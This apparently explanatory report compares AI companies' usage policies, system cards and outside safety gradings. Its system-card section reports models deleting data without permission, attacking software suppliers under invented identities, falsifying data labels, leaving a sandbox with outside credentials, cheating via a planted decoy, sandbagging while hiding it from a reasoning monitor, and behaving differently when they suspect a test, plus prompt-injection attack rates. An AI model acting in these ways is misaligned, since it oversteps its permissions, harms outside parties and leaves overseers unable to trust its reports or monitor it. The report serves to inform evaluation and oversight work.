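The number of restrictions in a policy ranged from six at the Technology Innovation Institute, in the United Arab Emirates, to 69 at Anthropic. OpenAI had 46 and Meta 44. These counts measure how finely a company divides its rules more than how strict they are, because one broad ban can cover as much as ten narrow ones.

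Klyman also measured the similarity of two policies as the share of the 127 restrictions on which they had the same score. This measure makes short policies look alike, because it counts a restriction that both omit as a match. Two policies with ten restrictions each and none in common would match on 107 of the 127, or 84 percent. The low scores are more informative. Anthropic's policy matched those of Meta, Amazon, Cohere and several others on less than 60 percent of the restrictions, so it differed from each of them on at least 51.

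The study is now history, and the current texts differ from its findings in several ways:

- **Politics.** Anthropic and OpenAI were both among the nine developers that restricted political content. OpenAI still forbids campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic has narrowed its rules to deception and disruption.
- **Eating disorders.** Only four policies mentioned them in 2024, and neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's was among the four. Both now forbid promoting them.
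- **Military use.** OpenAI had just deleted a line that prohibited "military and warfare" uses. It now reviews national security uses case by case.
- **Training on outputs.** In 2024, 22 of the 30 policies already prohibited either this or building a competing service. OpenAI's current text also names particular steps, such as writing training tasks and ranking answers.

### Licences for models that anyone can download

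Twelve of the developers in the study released their main model's weights for download. Their policies had an average of 24.5 restrictions, compared with 20 for the other developers. Klyman suggests that many of these twelve reused standard licences with long lists of restrictions, and that a developer may have little to lose by adding a restriction it can't enforce.

Meta's licence for Llama 2 (2023) prohibited using the model to operate "critical infrastructure, transportation technologies, or heavy machinery", but did not define these terms. Klyman points out that a robotics company could have broken the licence by using Llama 2 to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. Anthropic's current policy more usefully allows such work on stated conditions. The Llama 2 licence also made users responsible for third parties' legal claims arising from their use of the model. With Llama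 3.1, in July 2024, Meta began allowing users to train other models on the outputs.

xAI's licence for Grok 2 refers to a separate usage policy. It allows commercial use only if the customer and its affiliates follow the "guardrails" in xAI's acceptable use policy, which include obeying the law and not harming people or property. The same clause allows research and non-commercial use without that condition. The licence is revocable, so xAI can withdraw the right to use the model.

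Klyman doubts that courts would enforce many such licences. They are copyright licences, and it is unclear whether copyright protects a model's weights. Some legal scholars also argue that someone who passes a model on has no duty to enforce the restrictions against the next user. But Klyman expects most businesses to comply, because their lawyers won't want to take the risk.

### From the company to the app builder to the end user

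Many people use a model through an app that another firm has built. Anthropic applies its policy to these end users as well as to the app builder, although an end user may never have seen it. In practice, AI companies restrict end users mainly through their contracts with app builders. Under xAI's business contract, for example, the customer must follow the usage policy, including any later changes, and must not let third parties break the contract's restrictions.

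OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) promise to cover customers of its API (the service through which other software uses its models) if somebody claims that an output infringes intellectual property. But a customer can lose this protection because of something its end users knew or should have known.

Some chains are longer. DataRobot, which sells a platform for building AI systems, sets its own rules for customers in its 42-page *AI Policy* (2026), which it may update when the restrictions on third-party products change. The data platform Databricks instead posts a copy of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) for its customers. The copy goes out of date when OpenAI changes its rules, so a customer needs to check the original.

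Usage policies are harder to enforce on a platform that offers models from many companies. The platform can apply a different policy to each model, or apply the strictest rule on each subject to all of them. Klyman found little evidence in 2024 that platforms had built the tools to enforce other companies' policies.

OpenAI now requires prior approval for any service that gives third parties direct access to its models. Infobae's examples are model routers and AI gateways, which pass customers' requests on to one or more models. A firm that only builds a model into its own app does not need this approval.

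### Human review and disclosure

Anthropic requires a qualified person to "meaningfully review" high-risk advice before a customer delivers it, and high-risk recommendations before a customer acts on them. The reviewer must have the authority to change the advice or recommendation, training or experience in the field, and a licence if the law requires one for that work. The customer must also tell the affected person that it used AI, but need not say which model.

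Customers don't need this review for general information, such as an explanation of a law or a medical treatment. They can also skip it for a few decisions that wholly favour the person affected, if the law allows. An insurer could use Claude to approve and pay a claim in full without human review, but a qualified person would have to review a reduced payment.

A qualified person must be able to watch any machine the model controls and stop it at any time. If the connection to Anthropic fails, the machine must stop or stay in a safe state. The machine itself or a separate controller must limit speed, force and similar dangers, so that a mistaken output from the model cannot override those limits.

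OpenAI forbids customers from automating "high-stakes actions in sensitive areas without human review". It lists 12 example areas, which largely overlap with Anthropic's, but does not define adequate review or the reviewer's qualifications. Unlike Anthropic, it does not require customers to tell the affected person about the use of AI. It also forbids building or offering tools that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Practice Source quotes the October 2025 version of this rule, which did not mention building or offering tools. The new wording makes it clearer that people may ask ChatGPT about their own legal problems.

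Anthropic's text is less clear on that point. Its requirements apply to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation, which could in theory include a tenant asking about her own eviction. Requiring her to hire a lawyer before reading the answer would make little sense. The previous version at least partly avoided this problem because its requirements applied only to consumer-facing outputs, Neowin reported.

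### Approval, verification and government contracts

Companies can make exceptions to their own rules. OpenAI may exempt a particular partner from some restrictions after considering the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. The exemption applies only to that partner, that use and those conditions. OpenAI's *We're updating our Usage Policies* also states that express permissions in existing contracts continue to apply, so those contracts override the public text in places.

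Anthropic runs verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. These mainly affect the automatic safeguards, which can block legitimate work. A security researcher who tests a system with its owner's permission already complies with the policy, but the safeguards might still stop Claude from helping. Once Anthropic has verified the researcher, it can adjust the safeguards. Under the policy, a block does not by itself mean the customer has broken a rule.

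Anthropic's usage policy says it may agree to different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges that the contract and safeguards adequately limit the harm. The policy does not name any rule that such a contract must keep, so Anthropic could in principle relax its rules on weapons or surveillance for a government while keeping them for everyone else.

Customers need OpenAI's approval for all national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. OpenAI's *Principles for National Security Partnerships* rules out mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgment, and evading the law or oversight. Appropriate human judgment "does not require a human decision on every discrete system action"; people may instead set the types of target, the area and the duration in advance. OpenAI also defines mass surveillance partly as "unauthorized or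 unconstrained" monitoring, so much depends on what the law authorizes. The wording of contracts matters for the same reason. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon-OpenAI-Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*, the Defense Department wanted to use models for all lawful purposes, which OpenAI accepted and Anthropic refused.

### Sanctions

Anthropic may warn a customer or slow, limit, suspend or end their access if it merely suspects that they have broken its policy. OpenAI warns that violators may lose access or face "other penalties", and reserves the right to withhold access where it reasonably believes this is necessary to protect its service, its users or anyone else. Its policy offers an appeal. SpaceXSI lists suspension and termination as its most severe measures. None of the three policies specifies which sanction follows which violation, so a customer can't tell in advance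 whether a first violation will bring a warning or a ban.

OpenAI and Anthropic both treat child abuse material more seriously in their November texts. OpenAI reports apparent cases to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, an American nonprofit, and Anthropic reports the cases it detects to the relevant authorities.

Google uses automated systems and human review to find violations, according to its *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*. Anthropic also monitors use to enforce its policy. Klyman points out that this monitoring creates a privacy problem, because a company has to look closely at what people type to enforce rules on what they may ask for.

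### A worked example: ranking rental applicants

A letting firm wants a model to rank the applicants for each flat and answer their legal questions through a chatbot on the firm's website.

| Question | Under Anthropic's policy | Under OpenAI's policy |
|---|---|---|
| May the model rank applicants? | Yes, as a high-risk use | Probably, with human review, if the ranking is not social scoring or profiling |
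| Who must review the ranking? | A person qualified in the field who can change it | A human, with no stated qualification |
| Must the firm tell applicants that it used AI? | Yes | No express duty |
| May the chatbot explain housing law in general? | Yes | Yes |
| May it advise an applicant on her own case? | Only after a qualified person has reviewed the answer | If the advice requires a licence, only with appropriate involvement by a licensed professional |
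| What else applies to the chatbot? | It must disclose that it is AI | The firm may not imply that it holds professional credentials |

Anthropic's policy names the ranking of rental applications, so the ranking almost certainly requires review, but it is less clear how much review is enough. Suppose that 200 people apply for one flat, and an agent reads only the ten applications that the model ranked highest. The model has in effect rejected the other 190, and nobody has checked whether it was right. The firm could argue that a qualified person reviewed the ranking before choosing a tenant, but the word "meaningfully" suggests that this review is insufficient. The policy does not specify how many applications the agent must read.

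The firm might also try to avoid the requirements by changing what the model does. If Claude only copied each applicant's income from payslips and the firm's own formula produced the ranking, the exclusion for fixed rules would probably apply. A summary that described one applicant as "reliable" and another as "a risk" would be harder to classify, because the firm could call it internal analysis even though an agent who relied on it would in effect be acting on the model's recommendation. Anthropic also forbids every customer to rate people's trustworthiness without notification or consent, so the firm would be wise to tell applicants before it runs the ranking.

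OpenAI's policy probably allows the firm to rank applicants, but the wording leaves some doubt. It prohibits classifying individuals by their "social behavior, personal traits, or biometric data", including by profiling. Read broadly, this would stop the firm from ranking applicants at all, because late rent payments are behaviour and a steady job is a personal trait. A narrower reading is more plausible because OpenAI lists housing, employment and credit among the areas where customers may automate decisions with human review. Those entries would have little purpose if the policy prohibited every assessment of an applicant. Still, the firm should ask OpenAI before building its business on that reading.

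How the policies apply to the legal chatbot depends on whether it gives general information or advice. The legal limit on deposits is general information, but telling an applicant whether this landlord can refuse her because of her assistance dog is advice about her own rights. Anthropic's policy would require a qualified person to review that advice before she receives it, so the chatbot could not reply instantly. OpenAI's policy is more open to interpretation, because "appropriate involvement" could mean that a lawyer approves every answer, or that a lawyer designs the system and checks a sample. Local law determines whether giving the advice requires a licence. The firm must also obey housing and discrimination law, whichever model it chooses.

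### Should private companies set these rules?

Companies have practical reasons to write such rules. They can see how people misuse their models and can change a policy faster than a legislature can pass a law. They are also free, within limits, to refuse to help with things they find harmful. A customer who dislikes one policy can often choose another model. For example, a campaign manager can use Claude, and a writer of erotic fiction may do better with ChatGPT. Klyman sees drawbacks to this variety because users may break rules they don't know about, and developers are less likely to train their models to refuse things that few policies forbid.

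The objection is that these rules also restrict lawful speech. A town council candidate who asks ChatGPT to write a campaign leaflet breaks OpenAI's policy, even if the leaflet is honest. In the United States, she could challenge a government ban on such leaflets under the First Amendment, but the amendment does not restrain private companies. Klyman gives other examples of useful work that broad rules can block, such as advising drug users on reducing risks or helping sex workers reply to clients. Better drafting can avoid some of these problems. Anthropic's current rule on drugs covers illegally making, buying, selling or distributing them, which appears to leave room for safety advice.

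Klyman also objects that companies write the rules without input from users and mainly to reduce their own risks. Large customers may be able to negotiate different terms, but individuals cannot, and the public often can't see the negotiated terms. The Intercept (2026) made this complaint about OpenAI's Pentagon contract, warning readers not to expect proof that the contract kept to the company's stated limits. In its principles, OpenAI rejects the idea that "a small group of private actors" should decide how governments use AI, yet it still decides which governments and uses to approve.

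Relying on the law alone would also carry risks. As Tech Policy Press points out, the Pentagon's demand for any lawful use implies that domestic mass surveillance is sometimes legal. EFF, an American civil liberties group, argues that the government has long read the applicable laws loosely enough to permit such surveillance. A company's refusal may therefore protect people where the law does not. Public rules also don't always leave more room for speech than company policies do. Klyman notes that Chinese guidance lists 31 risks that developers must prohibit, including content that subverts state power.

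The case for private rules is therefore strongest where they protect people other than the customer, such as the rental applicants, who had no say in which model the firm used. Rules that restrict what customers can lawfully say to willing readers are the hardest to defend, above all OpenAI's ban on campaigning. Competition gives customers some protection, but only while comparable models with different rules remain available. Special contracts with governments need more openness, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in its policy to publish the terms.

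## What model cards and system cards disclose

In a system card, a company reports whether a new model has crossed a threshold in its safety framework and how well the model refuses requests that the usage policy forbids. Two recent examples are OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on September 3, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22. Anthropic released a newer model in two versions on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations have to apply for Mythos.

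### Order, length and conclusions

The Astra card has roughly 40,000 words. It opens with a change log and a seven-point safety overview. The next chapters cover training data, use inside OpenAI, harmful requests, jailbreaks, health advice and factual errors. Two long chapters then cover alignment and monitorability (whether a monitor can detect misbehavior from the model's reasoning and actions). OpenAI applies its Preparedness Framework only in chapter 10, although the overview gives the Critical rating for cybersecurity.

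Anthropic puts the framework results first. In the Opus 5.5 summary, they come before cyberattacks, harmful requests and the model's behaviour as an agent. The Fable and Mythos 5.2 card has the same order, judging by Mowshowitz's review, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 ran to 319 pages.

| Risk | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Over the threshold for known weapons (CB-1), under the one for new weapons (CB-2) | High, not Critical |
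| Cyberattacks | No threshold; "no indication" of novel offensive capabilities | Critical |
| Automated AI research | Below the threshold | Below High |
| Misalignment | Risk of catastrophic harm is "low" | No threshold; better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, its predecessor |

Some of Anthropic's conclusions depend on other documents. In its summary, Anthropic places Opus 5.5 below CB-2 partly because the model differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and shares several weaknesses that ruled out CB-2 for that model. For misalignment, it refers readers to the August 2026 Risk Report. In July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 described the alignment risk of an earlier model, Fable 5, as "very low". By September the assessment was "low", which Anthropic attributed to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity evaluations.

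### Results with methods and results without

One of the best-documented results in the Astra card is a comparison of how often Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol misbehave as coding agents. OpenAI took 54,218 past tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding tool, and had each model write the next turn. Another model simulated the software tools' responses, and an automated monitor graded each turn for misbehaviour from 0 to 4. At level 3 or above, which includes deleting data without permission, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times.

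OpenAI also gives reasons for caution. A judge model asked to pick the real record from a pair chose the simulated one 42.6 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean it could not tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6 percent of tasks, compared with 2.8 percent for Sol. Excluding the tasks where either model showed such awareness did not remove the difference between them.

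OpenAI reports other results in less detail. In one test, it planted a decoy that a model could attack to cheat on a very hard cyber problem. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol made a substantial attack on the decoy 55.4 percent of the time and Astra never did, but the text does not give the number of attempts. OpenAI warns that Astra's zero rate in this test does not establish that it would respect limits elsewhere.

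OpenAI makes some statements that readers have to take on trust. The chapter on training describes the data as "diverse datasets" and names none of them. OpenAI reports that Astra has become much better at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, which makes that reasoning less useful for monitoring. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that it did not cause this by grading the reasoning directly, but it presents no evidence.

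Anthropic's executive summary mostly compares Opus 5.5 with earlier models, using phrases such as "slightly lower" and "broadly comparable". The unfavourable comparisons include agent tests without Anthropic's production safeguards, in which Opus 5.5 refused a smaller share of malicious requests than any other model evaluated.

### What outside testers contributed

Five outside organizations contributed to the Astra card. Gray Swan, which sells automated security testing, tried to hijack the model with instructions hidden in web pages, files and other content. With 15 attempts per scenario, its attacks succeeded an estimated 8.5 percent of the time, down from 27.0 percent for Sol. SecureBio, a nonprofit working on biological risks, tested the model's biological knowledge and skills, and the security firm Irregular tested its cyber capabilities.

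One of the most unfavorable results came from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, which gave Astra difficult cyber exercises in a simulation where internet access appeared to be open by accident. In 60 of 499 runs where the instructions did not mention internet access, Astra attacked outside software suppliers, for example by inventing identities to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. It did so in 2 of 500 runs where the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access. Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and AISI does not yet know how much this affected its actions.

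Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to a near-final version of Astra for three days and could see its reasoning on two of them. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 percent of samples at one setting and 50.6 percent at a higher one. Given this awareness and the short testing time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about alignment either way. AISI also ran short of time and did not complete its tests of how well people could monitor Astra as an agent.

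Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the underlying model before release. Anthropic ran its own test in a deliberately weak sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1 percent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39 percent for Mythos 5. Part of the improvement could come from recognizing the test, because the 5.2 models suspected they were being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic accepts that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

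### How to check a claim about a dangerous capability

McCaslin and colleagues proposed a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), because published results often lacked the information outsiders needed to judge their quality. The standard has 28 criteria in six categories and includes examples of excellent reporting. Companies can use it as a checklist when they write a card, and outsiders can use it to grade one. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) applies it to three reports from spring 2025. All three predate the standard, so the comparison shows what companies disclosed before they had it.

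A shorter check is to look for the task, how testers drew out the model's ability, the human baseline, the threshold and the uncertainty. The table applies this check to TroubleshootingBench, one of the four tests behind OpenAI's decision to treat Astra as High in biology.

| What a reader needs | What OpenAI reports | What the text leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Task | 156 short-answer questions about mistakes in 52 laboratory protocols that are not available online, written by scientists with PhDs and reviewed by other experts | How OpenAI graded the answers |
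| Drawing out ability | Various prompts and tools "where relevant", and a second score adjusted for refusals | Which methods OpenAI used here, and how many attempts Astra had |
| Human baseline | 12 independent experts with PhDs | Their time limits, tools and individual scores |
| Threshold | 36.4 percent, the 80th percentile of the experts | How well such a score predicts real help to a novice |
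| Uncertainty | 48.44 percent, or 63.46 percent after the adjustment | A confidence interval |

The two scores differ because Astra refused some questions. OpenAI counts each refusal as a correct answer in the adjusted score, which makes that score an upper bound. SecureBio leaves out refused questions. The gap between OpenAI's two scores implies that Astra refused about 15 percent of the questions, so SecureBio's method would give about 57 percent (48.44 ÷ 0.85). Astra exceeds the threshold under all three scoring methods.

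The missing confidence interval matters a little more. If the 156 questions were independent, a 95 percent interval around the unadjusted score would run from about 41 to 56 percent, well above the threshold. But each protocol has three questions, and a model that answers one correctly may also answer the other two correctly. In the extreme case, where the three answers are always all right or all wrong, there are in effect only 52 questions, and the interval would run from about 35 to 62 percent, which just includes the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, because with only 12 experts the 80th percentile depends on the best two or three.

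Whether Astra passed another of the four tests depends entirely on how refusals are treated. It correctly answered 63.33 percent of 60 questions on tacit laboratory knowledge, below the 80 percent threshold, but its score adjusted for refusals was 90 percent. Counting that test, Astra passed three of the four thresholds. OpenAI thinks two of those three tests may be saturated, so that they no longer separate stronger models from weaker ones, but it still treats Astra as High as a precaution. The evidence is good enough for that decision, because if it is wrong, OpenAI will only have applied stricter safeguards than necessary.

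### Claims that a model is below a threshold

Wrongly placing Astra below Critical in biology would be more dangerous, and the evidence for that placement is weaker. OpenAI used four tests in which the model predicts experimental results, such as which coronaviruses can enter the cells of which mammals. Astra missed all four thresholds. It came closest on a test about virus shells used in gene therapy, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. For the other three, OpenAI writes that setting a threshold "is difficult" and that it relied partly on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. The text gives no human scores for any of the four tests.

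A model can also score low for reasons other than a lack of ability. In one test OpenAI used, Astra had to find the one protein out of five that would bind to a target, without being told that there was only one. It scored 0 percent. Picking one protein at random each time would probably have scored about 20 percent, so the result shows little about Astra's knowledge of proteins. OpenAI is now retiring the test, mainly because some interim versions of the model had worked out from a variable's name that there was only one right answer.

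The monitorability chapter gives a stronger reason for doubt. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose in a test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8 to 68.9 percent. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor reading its reasoning caught fewer than 11 percent of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100 percent for Sol. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it underperforms on its own. But a model that did could appear to be below a threshold when it isn't, and OpenAI doesn't return to this possibility when it explains why Astra is not Critical in biology.

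### Long cards and withheld details

Critics object that long cards can bury the decisive facts. AISI's finding about attacks on software suppliers, for example, appears deep in the alignment chapter and not in the seven-point overview. In the overview, OpenAI describes Astra as stronger than Sol at "staying within its authorized scope". That claim and AISI's finding can both be true, but OpenAI gives no figure for Sol on AISI's test, so readers can't compare the two models on it. Even Mowshowitz, who has reviewed many of these cards, now concentrates on what is new in each.

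Shorter cards draw complaints too. An earlier post on the same blog, *GPT 5.5*, called OpenAI's card for that model "stingy" compared with Anthropic's. A long card with a good summary would answer both complaints, and OpenAI and Anthropic have partly provided this. OpenAI's Astra overview is a separate page that includes some bad news, notably that the model has become harder to monitor. Anthropic (2026) condenses each card into a table, but the table for Claude Sonnet 5.5 refers readers to the card for capabilities and to the usage policy for acceptable uses.

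The companies have good reasons to withhold some details. Publishing a detailed biological test could help someone build a weapon. Published questions can also end up in training data, so a high score may reflect memory. OpenAI suspects this happened with ExploitBench, a public test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, on which Astra scored 100 percent. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, then recalled a different published flaw and used that one. OpenAI therefore built a second version from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data cutoff.

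These reasons justify keeping the questions and answers secret, but they are much weaker grounds for omitting the number of attempts, the confidence interval or the conditions under which the experts worked. Companies can show the sensitive part to a few trusted outsiders, and *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* notes that several already share many details with government AI safety institutes. It also argues that fuller public reporting would let more experts find flaws and suggest better methods. Private review can't replace this wider scrutiny, and readers have to trust that the reviewers saw what they needed.

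### Disclosure across the industry

Most model cards are much shorter than these two and describe much smaller models. Liang and colleagues analysed 32,111 of them on Hugging Face in *What's documented in AI?* (2024). Most models with substantial downloads had a card, but the cards varied widely in how informative they were. Many discussed data at length, sometimes more than the model itself. The researchers also added detailed cards to 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, which was moderately associated with higher weekly downloads. That gives developers a modest commercial reason to write a card, though not necessarily to include unfavourable results.

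A later and much smaller study, *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025), graded 100 Hugging Face cards on 11 subjects. More than 90 percent covered the model's architecture, test metrics and computing needs. Only about 60 percent listed unsuitable uses, and about 20 percent discussed interpretability, or how far people can understand the model's inner workings. Much as in the Astra card, technical results were easier to find than information about their limits.

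*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the third edition of a yearly project, scores companies out of 100 on what they disclose about their main models, including in their cards. Companies get one point for each indicator they satisfy. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. This doesn't prove that any particular company became more secretive, because the average can also fall when the indicators or the companies change.

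The index found that companies tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests but say much less about their methods, the role of third parties, and whether test questions overlapped with training data. Outsiders also had trouble reproducing the results. All five of the companies it scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, ranked in the middle. The researchers suggest that big companies want to avoid an embarrassing rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent.

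Documentation is thinner for agents. For *The AI Agent Index*, Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025) gathered public information on deployed agents and wrote to their developers. They found ample information on the agents' capabilities but limited information on safety and risk management. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) narrows the selection to 30 widely used agents and covers each in more depth, under six headings that include evaluation and safety.

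A model's card does not fully describe an agent built on it, because the instructions and permissions around the model also affect what the agent does. In OpenAI's tests of office work, Sol caused harm such as unauthorized purchases or data leaks in 18.8 percent of cases. The rate fell to 8.0 percent when OpenAI gave Sol a policy on when to ask the user for approval. For Astra, the same policy lowered the rate only from 3.4 to 3.0 percent. OpenAI covers its own always-on agents, called dots, in an appendix added to the Astra card on September 29. A firm that builds an agent on another company's model would have to run such tests itself, since the model's card cannot cover permissions that the firm chooses later.

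## How outside graders score the documents

Outside graders score companies' safety documents so that readers can compare companies without reading hundreds of pages. Before scoring, graders decide which questions to ask, what evidence to accept, how many people will score the documents and how much each answer counts. These choices affect the scores, so even careful graders can rank the same companies differently.

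### From criteria to a grade

*A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) set out seven criteria for grading safety frameworks when only four companies had published one. The two effectiveness criteria are whether the framework would keep risks acceptable if the company followed it (credibility) and whether it allows for surprises and failures (robustness). The three adherence criteria are whether the commitments are feasible, whether staff are likely to comply, and whether those staff have enough resources and independence. The two assurance criteria are whether outsiders can understand the commitments and whether third parties check them.

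Each criterion has two to four indicators, 21 in all. For robustness, a grader looks for safety margins, overlapping safeguards, stress tests and regular revisions. The grader then marks the framework on each criterion from A to F, including E. A framework earns a B if it mostly satisfies the criterion and needs only minor improvement, and a D if it partially satisfies it and needs major improvement.

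Alaga and colleagues advise against combining the seven marks into one, because the criteria are unlikely to matter equally. A framework with an F for both credibility and robustness and an A for everything else would average between a B and a C, even though nobody would have reason to think it worked. They suggest that graders who still want a single mark could multiply the scores for effectiveness, adherence and assurance, each with its own weight. A very low score in any category would then sharply lower the overall mark, but the weights would not affect the ranking, since they would multiply every framework's result by the same number.

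Graders can apply the rubric in three ways. In a survey, independent experts each assign marks. In a Delphi study, they also see each other's anonymous reasons, discuss them and may revise their marks, though some may follow the best-known expert. In an audit, graders see confidential documents and interview staff, which requires the company's cooperation. Alaga and colleagues think audits are particularly useful for judging credibility and all three adherence criteria. The large gradings published since the rubric have relied mainly on public material, so they are weakest on those four criteria.

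### The main gradings

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), a study done at the French nonprofit SaferAI, grades twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It covers only the frameworks, not model cards or research papers. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three headings, and two more reviewed all the scores. The totals ranged from 34 percent for Anthropic to 8 percent for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18 percent.

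SaferAI also publishes its own ratings. The July 2025 edition likewise used 65 criteria, according to Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025), and its results were almost the same, with 35 percent for Anthropic and 33 percent for OpenAI. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in the first edition, in October 2024, but that edition gave credit for all public documents. SaferAI later narrowed the evidence to the frameworks, so the lower scores do not show that the frameworks had become weaker.

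A third study, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), scored 16 companies on eight commitments they made in 2023 and 2024, on subjects such as testing by simulated attackers, the security of model weights and public reporting. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. A company got a point for an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 contained enough evidence that it had met that indicator. The average score was 53 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 percent and Apple lowest at 13 percent.

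The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broadest grading. Its summer edition, published in July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, including current harms, safety frameworks and existential safety. An independent panel of experts does the evaluation, according to *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), a press release for the previous edition. The institute also surveys companies, and five leading companies responded for the first time in that edition.

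| Company | Stelling and colleagues: framework text | Wang and colleagues: White House commitments | Future of Life Institute: July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 80% | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | 33% | 83% | C (2.28) |
| Meta | 21% | 67% | D+ (1.32) |
| Google or Google DeepMind | 20% | 77% | C (2.01) |
| Microsoft | 18% | 73% | Not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | 67% | Not graded |
| xAI | 16% | Not graded | F (0.65) |

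The percentages in the first two columns are not comparable because the grading standards differ. Anthropic scored 80 percent when a single adequate disclosure earned a full point, and 34 percent when full marks required meeting the highest possible standard.

Between the winter and summer editions of the index, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers found weakened or abandoned pause commitments at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Anthropic still received the highest grade for safety frameworks, a B-.

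### How the scoring rules shape the result

Stelling and colleagues use a seven-step scale: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100 percent. Firm wording is supposed to earn more than discretionary wording. On the criterion for halting development, four companies, including OpenAI and xAI, share the highest score, 50 percent. OpenAI's commitment to halt development at Critical does not mention withdrawing a model already in use. xAI says it "may temporarily fully shut down" a system if the risks are "material and unjustifiable". A reader who sees only the scores can't tell these very different promises apart. The written reasons, which the researchers published for all 780 scores, are more useful.

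Small disagreements over grades can also change the ranking. If the 65 criteria counted equally, raising one from 25 to 50 percent would add about 0.4 points to a company's total. Three such changes would put OpenAI ahead of Anthropic. Meta leads Google DeepMind by one point because it scores 15 percent on governance and Google DeepMind scores 12 percent. Their scores under the other three headings add up to the same number.

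Wang and colleagues had two people score every item separately. The two agreed on 363 of 480 items, or 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. They call this substantial agreement. But slightly more than half of the final scores were a yes, so two people guessing yes at that rate would have agreed about half the time, and the scorers got roughly halfway from that level to perfect agreement. Much of the disagreement came from the commitments themselves, since it is hard to decide whether a company has done enough to "protect children". Stelling and colleagues have no comparable figure because their reviewers checked existing scores rather than producing a second set.

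Weighting also affects the rankings in the White House grading. Google scores 77 percent and Microsoft 73 percent if all 30 indicators count equally, but Microsoft leads by 74 to 72 percent if the eight commitments count equally. The order changes because Google did better on public reporting, which has seven of the indicators but is only one of the commitments.

How graders treat rules that do not apply can matter even more. Companies that make no audio or images automatically received all four points for watermarking them. Those points equal 13 percent, which was Apple's entire score, so a text-only company that had published nothing about safety would have tied with Apple. The average score for the security of model weights is also inconsistent, at 17 percent in the paper's abstract and 23 percent in its results table. The whole difference comes from Palantir, an American data company,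 which is listed at 0 percent in the text and 100 percent in the table.

The AI Safety Index converts numerical scores to letter grades, which makes some differences look larger than they are. The Future of Life Institute sets a B- at 2.7 and a C+ at 2.3, and its published grades show that it rounds down. Anthropic missed a B- by 0.04 points and OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02. OpenAI had a C+ in the winter edition, so its fall to a C could reflect a very small change.

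### A worked example: the security of Amazon's models

Wang et al. and Stelling et al. both graded how well companies protect model weights from theft. Amazon did poorly in Wang et al.'s grading but came top in Stelling et al.'s.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Has Amazon shown that it follows three particular practices? | How precisely does Amazon's framework describe its security measures, and what shows that they are sufficient? |
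| Evidence | Anything Amazon had published by the end of 2024 | Only the framework, which Amazon published in 2025 |
| Scale | Yes or no for each practice | Seven steps from 0 to 100 percent |
| Finding | Evidence of a secure environment for weights, but not of a program to detect insider threats or of limits on staff access | Nearly three pages of detail, including named encryption standards and mathematical methods for verifying some measures |
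| Mark | 33% | 74% |

Anthropic, by contrast, did better in the White House grading. It scored 67 percent there and was the only company credited in the text with an insider-threat program. Stelling and colleagues gave it 40 percent because its framework described basic security in detail but the stricter ASL-3 level only in general terms.

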